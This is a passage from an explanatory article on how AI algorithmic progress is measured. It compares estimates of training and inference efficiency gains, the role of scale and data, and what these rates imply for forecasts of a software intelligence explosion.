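That difference arises because researchers measure every gain against a reference algorithm, an older method used as the baseline. With scale-dependent innovations, the choice of baseline affects the rate of progress as well as the size of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, all of the same design, trained with more compute every year. In the data they use, the compute of leading models grows 4.2-fold a year. Measured against LSTMs, the gain rises by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind with every increase in compute. Measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress is 0%.

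After five years, the comparison with LSTMs would show a further 11-fold gain, but a developer who already had a dense transformer in the first year would not have benefited from it. Rapid progress relative to a fixed old method therefore does not imply any improvement on current methods.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the first version's numbers to separate the two sources of progress. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain over LSTMs was 21,400-fold as compute grew, but it would have been only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With compute fixed, the halving time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

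The 0% in the example depends on treating mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but both found that it kept growing with compute. If it does grow with compute, progress relative to dense transformers was above zero, and scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the total.

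### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The factor of 352 is extrapolated from very small models. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, varying the exponents within a plausible range gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The experiments are much stronger evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale than they are for any particular total.

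The transformer's fitted exponent of 0.094 is in line with a separate study that split text the same way and found 0.092 to 0.106. There is little comparable research on LSTMs, though, and they may have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. They used that improvement, but acknowledge that more extensive tuning could narrow the gap with transformers or change how it grows.

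*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between designs can almost disappear in models of 1.3 billion parameters when researchers tune all of them carefully. Those models are over 40 times the size of the largest in Gundlach's experiments. But they are modern designs, so the result does not show that a well-tuned LSTM from the 2010s would have matched a transformer.

Recurrent networks as a class may not scale badly. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same training compute. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out LSTM variants developed after 2018, which is reasonable for a historical question because developers in 2017 could only switch from the LSTMs they had. But the 352-fold gain is therefore relative to one old design, not to recurrent networks in general.

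The experiments may have understated the transformer's advantage because the models read passages of only 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues had noted that transformers may gain more over recurrent networks when passages are long.

Anson Ho, a joint first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts much of the argument. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he writes that the experiments lend "quite a bit of weight" to scale-dependence as a reason why measured progress has been so fast. He objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", because the way gains depend on scale may change with scale. He also points out that models improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent innovations but can be explained by better data.

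### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments don't measure the effect of changes in data. Ho credits Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, with the best argument that data has been the main source of progress. Millidge argued in 2025 that developers had moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue.

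Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training data with those from better model recipes. They trained models using combinations of published recipes (GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and public text collections (OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb) from 2019 to 2025, at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured the collection most similar to it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

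These gains overlap, as the gains in the ablations did. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year from the oldest pair to the newest, or about 15-fold over six years.

The result is compatible with Gundlach's, because Patel and Han's design excludes both of the large scale-dependent changes. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so their comparison starts after the switch from LSTMs. They also searched for the best balance of model size and data for every combination, which removes the difference between Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's. On the model side, that leaves the later refinements, which both studies found save little compute in small models. Patel and Han think the refinements mattered more for making very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory.

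Better data is also a poor explanation for the 22,000-fold figure. Most of the models behind that figure were trained on the benchmark's own text, so newer web collections could hardly have helped them. Better data is a more plausible explanation for recent progress in answering questions and solving problems, because developers can choose training text that targets those skills.

It is unclear how much of the 12-fold gain carries over to large models. Small models have little capacity, so poor text hurts them more. Patel and Han suspect that a large model may do better with a larger, less filtered dataset. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

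## Newer estimates and their use in AI forecasts

Most estimates since late 2025 use test scores instead of loss, and they tend to exceed the roughly threefold yearly gain found in 2024. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at FutureTech used the cost of running a model in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Ho, Denain and colleagues put scores from 38 tests on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, tracks the smallest training runs that reach a given score. Anson Ho gave an overall judgement in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026.

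| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Computation to run an open model at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | about 3 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability, among the most capable models | about 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training compute to match an existing capability, post-training included, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
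| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | All training compute, post-training included (a judgement) | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |

### Why the estimates differ

The figure of 3 from *The Price of Progress* is for inference, or running a finished model. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the price of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. They then estimated how fast the price of running the test fell at a fixed score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, it fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

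Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and more competition. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can charge little more than the cost of the hardware. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3. In the full sample, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

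*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small models improve as the large ones do, even if nobody finds a cheaper way to train the large ones, so the match with the 2024 figure for training does not confirm either figure.

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a capability *C* for each of 179 models from 1,324 test scores, then related it to training compute *F*:

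C = k · ln F + b

Here *k* is the benefit from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. The estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

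This method partly avoids Whitfill's objection that developers with better algorithms may choose different amounts of compute, since *k* comes from models with the same algorithms. But *k* depends on only 12 models from one company. Using only the LLaMA 3.1 models gives a rate of 20 times a year, while using either of the two older generations gives 4 or 5. The equation also assumes that *k* never changes, which rules out scale-dependent gains.

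MIRI's much higher figures describe catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. For each capability level, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, gives 60-fold a year.

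Distillation probably explains some of the gap. Researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, not its teacher's. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves compute for a company that wants to match an existing model, but a company building the most capable model has no better teacher to learn from. The Rosetta Stone estimate leaves out distilled models.

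The estimate also depends on which models are chosen. It rose from 6 to 9 when Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the highest *b* at each date instead of the most capable ones. Drawing a line through only a few record-setting models can also give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which would compound to a 244-million-fold efficiency gain over twelve months.

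Ho tries to cover all of training with his own figure of 10, including post-training, which the 2024 study left out. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. He doesn't derive his figure from a formula, and says his answer might vary from day to day.

### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

These estimates don't separate what the whole field learns from what one company keeps to itself. Another FutureTech study tried to do so with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

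ln(s / (1 − s)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where *s* is the score after a correction for guessing. The period term is the same for every model released in one of three periods, so it captures progress that all developers share. The developer term is the same for every model from one company and captures its lasting advantage, the "secret sauce". The remainder is whatever is peculiar to a single model.

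A term of size δ has the same effect on the score as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). The term for the last period is 0.692 and β is 0.789, which gives a factor of 7.5. A model from late 2024 therefore needed 7.5 times less compute than one from early 2023 to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year.

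The gain was uneven, though. The term for the middle period, which ended in June 2024, is 0.702, so the fit shows no shared progress after that month. For the ten major developers alone, the coefficients imply only about a 2.2-fold gain, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

The differences between developers are larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even within the same company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. These differences are direct evidence against the 2024 study's assumption that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. The developer terms remove lasting differences between companies, but Whitfill's bias could remain if a company spends more compute on its best recipes.

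Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Between the first and last periods, the best score rose from 30% (Llama 2 70B) to 85% (GPT-4.5), while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. According to the fitted equation, the extra compute alone should have raised the score by more than this, but GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicts for a model of its size, date and developer.

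Better methods made a much bigger difference below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Compute remains the main driver of progress at the frontier even when models that depend on such estimates are left out. The study excludes ten reasoning models, and adding them makes frontier progress somewhat less dependent on scale.

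### From a yearly rate to a forecast

Forecasters use these rates to project effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better algorithms. In the data behind Gundlach's experiments, physical compute grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8) if algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, the rate for a halving time of eight months, and 42-fold if they improve 10-fold.

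The same rate can be used to estimate when a small budget will be enough for a capability that is now expensive. A developer with a hundredth of the necessary compute has to wait for a 100-fold fall:

years = ln 100 / ln(gain per year)

A 100-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency takes about 4.4 years if the compute needed halves every eight months, and 2 years if efficiency improves 10 times a year. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year gives a range of 6.6 years to 14 months.

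MIRI's catch-up rate suits this second calculation because a latecomer can distil an existing model, but it would overstate progress in a projection of the most capable models. If growing compute produces part of the measured gain, as scale-dependence implies, a forecast in which compute growth slows should also use a lower rate of algorithmic progress.

The choice of rate greatly affects forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, one of the best-known forecasts of human-level AI, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Ho cites the blogger Scott Alexander's criticism that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

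Other models let the rate of progress change. In the takeoff forecast that accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, progress depends on research effort, and AI systems supply more and more of that effort. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues cite the group's work as an example of work in which estimates like theirs are central. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, also limits how far progress in automated tasks can make up for tasks that still need people. Its elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, where 0 would mean that no task can replace another.

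### The software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes the systems more capable or more numerous, and progress keeps accelerating without additional chips. Whether this can happen depends largely on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

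Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do. If *r* is above 1, that increase more than offsets the extra research needed for the next doubling, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

Researchers estimate *r* from history:

r = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

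In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) measured research effort by the growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The published rates of algorithmic progress give very different returns to research effort when divided by this growth rate.

| Rate of efficiency progress | Gain per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent gains in Gundlach's experiments | 1.09 times | 0.1 |
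| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| The 2024 language-model preprint | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Prices of open models | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Anson Ho's judgement | 10 times | 2.7 |

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2025 report on the subject for Forethought, objected that a rate of 3 times a year is too low. If so, estimates of *r* based on it are also too low and understate the chance of an explosion. Ho agrees that the rate is too low. Moving from 3 to 10 times a year roughly doubles *r* if research effort grew at the same pace. But he is unsure whether progress was already that fast before the recent rise of post-training. His figure also concerns training, whereas the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can support depends on how much compute it takes to run them.

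The counterargument is that the measured gains depend on scale. If growing training runs produced most of them, much of the progress these formulas attribute to research would stop once compute was fixed. The top row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the transformer and Chinchilla's rule don't count as research progress at all. This understates research's contribution, because the transformer also saved compute at a fixed scale. The row also excludes better data, which might keep improving without larger training runs.

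Tadepalli's model combines estimates from three papers with FutureTech authors and one on computer vision. For an explosion to occur, AI must also take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold up the rest. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress had by far the largest effect of any input. The share was zero in the fifth of draws where progress was slowest and 85% in the fifth where it was fastest.

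Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck. Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong and leans against an explosion, though he does not rule one out. Phil Trammell raised another obstacle in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*: millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results.

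### New evidence from late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of its pretraining progress, which gives the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a common measure that developers could use to set shared safety standards.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures with a colleague for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

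This evidence is independent of the FutureTech and Epoch estimates but measures something different. Loss falls with more compute as well as with better algorithms and data, so a sevenfold change in its slope does not mean a sevenfold change in algorithmic progress. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it fixed the problem, two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at almost the same time. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

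In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, proposed the rule for dividing compute that Chinchilla later corrected. In December, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

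Kaplan's evidence about compute, which comes from inside Anthropic, is hard to reconcile with FutureTech's finding that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance. The periods differ, and FutureTech excluded reasoning models, which have since come to dominate the frontier. The compute figures may also be wrong. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate for GPT-4.5 of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, some 40 times the upper limit Kaplan gives for most of the 2026 Claude models. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If such errors have grown over time, studies that rely on public estimates have attributed to compute some progress that came from better algorithms.

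The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, rather than on a historical halving time.

That speed-up can be interpreted in other ways. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, compares the companies' results on Epoch AI's capability index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone method. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change. Both companies may therefore have had the same one-off boost from training models to reason, with Anthropic's coming later.

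Davidson, who had argued that the 3-times rate was too low, became only moderately more confident of an explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that additional AI labour has already made research about twice as fast, although compute growth has not accelerated. This rules out the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck, but compute could still become one later, especially if progress depends on scale-dependent algorithms. He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Even without one, he expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.
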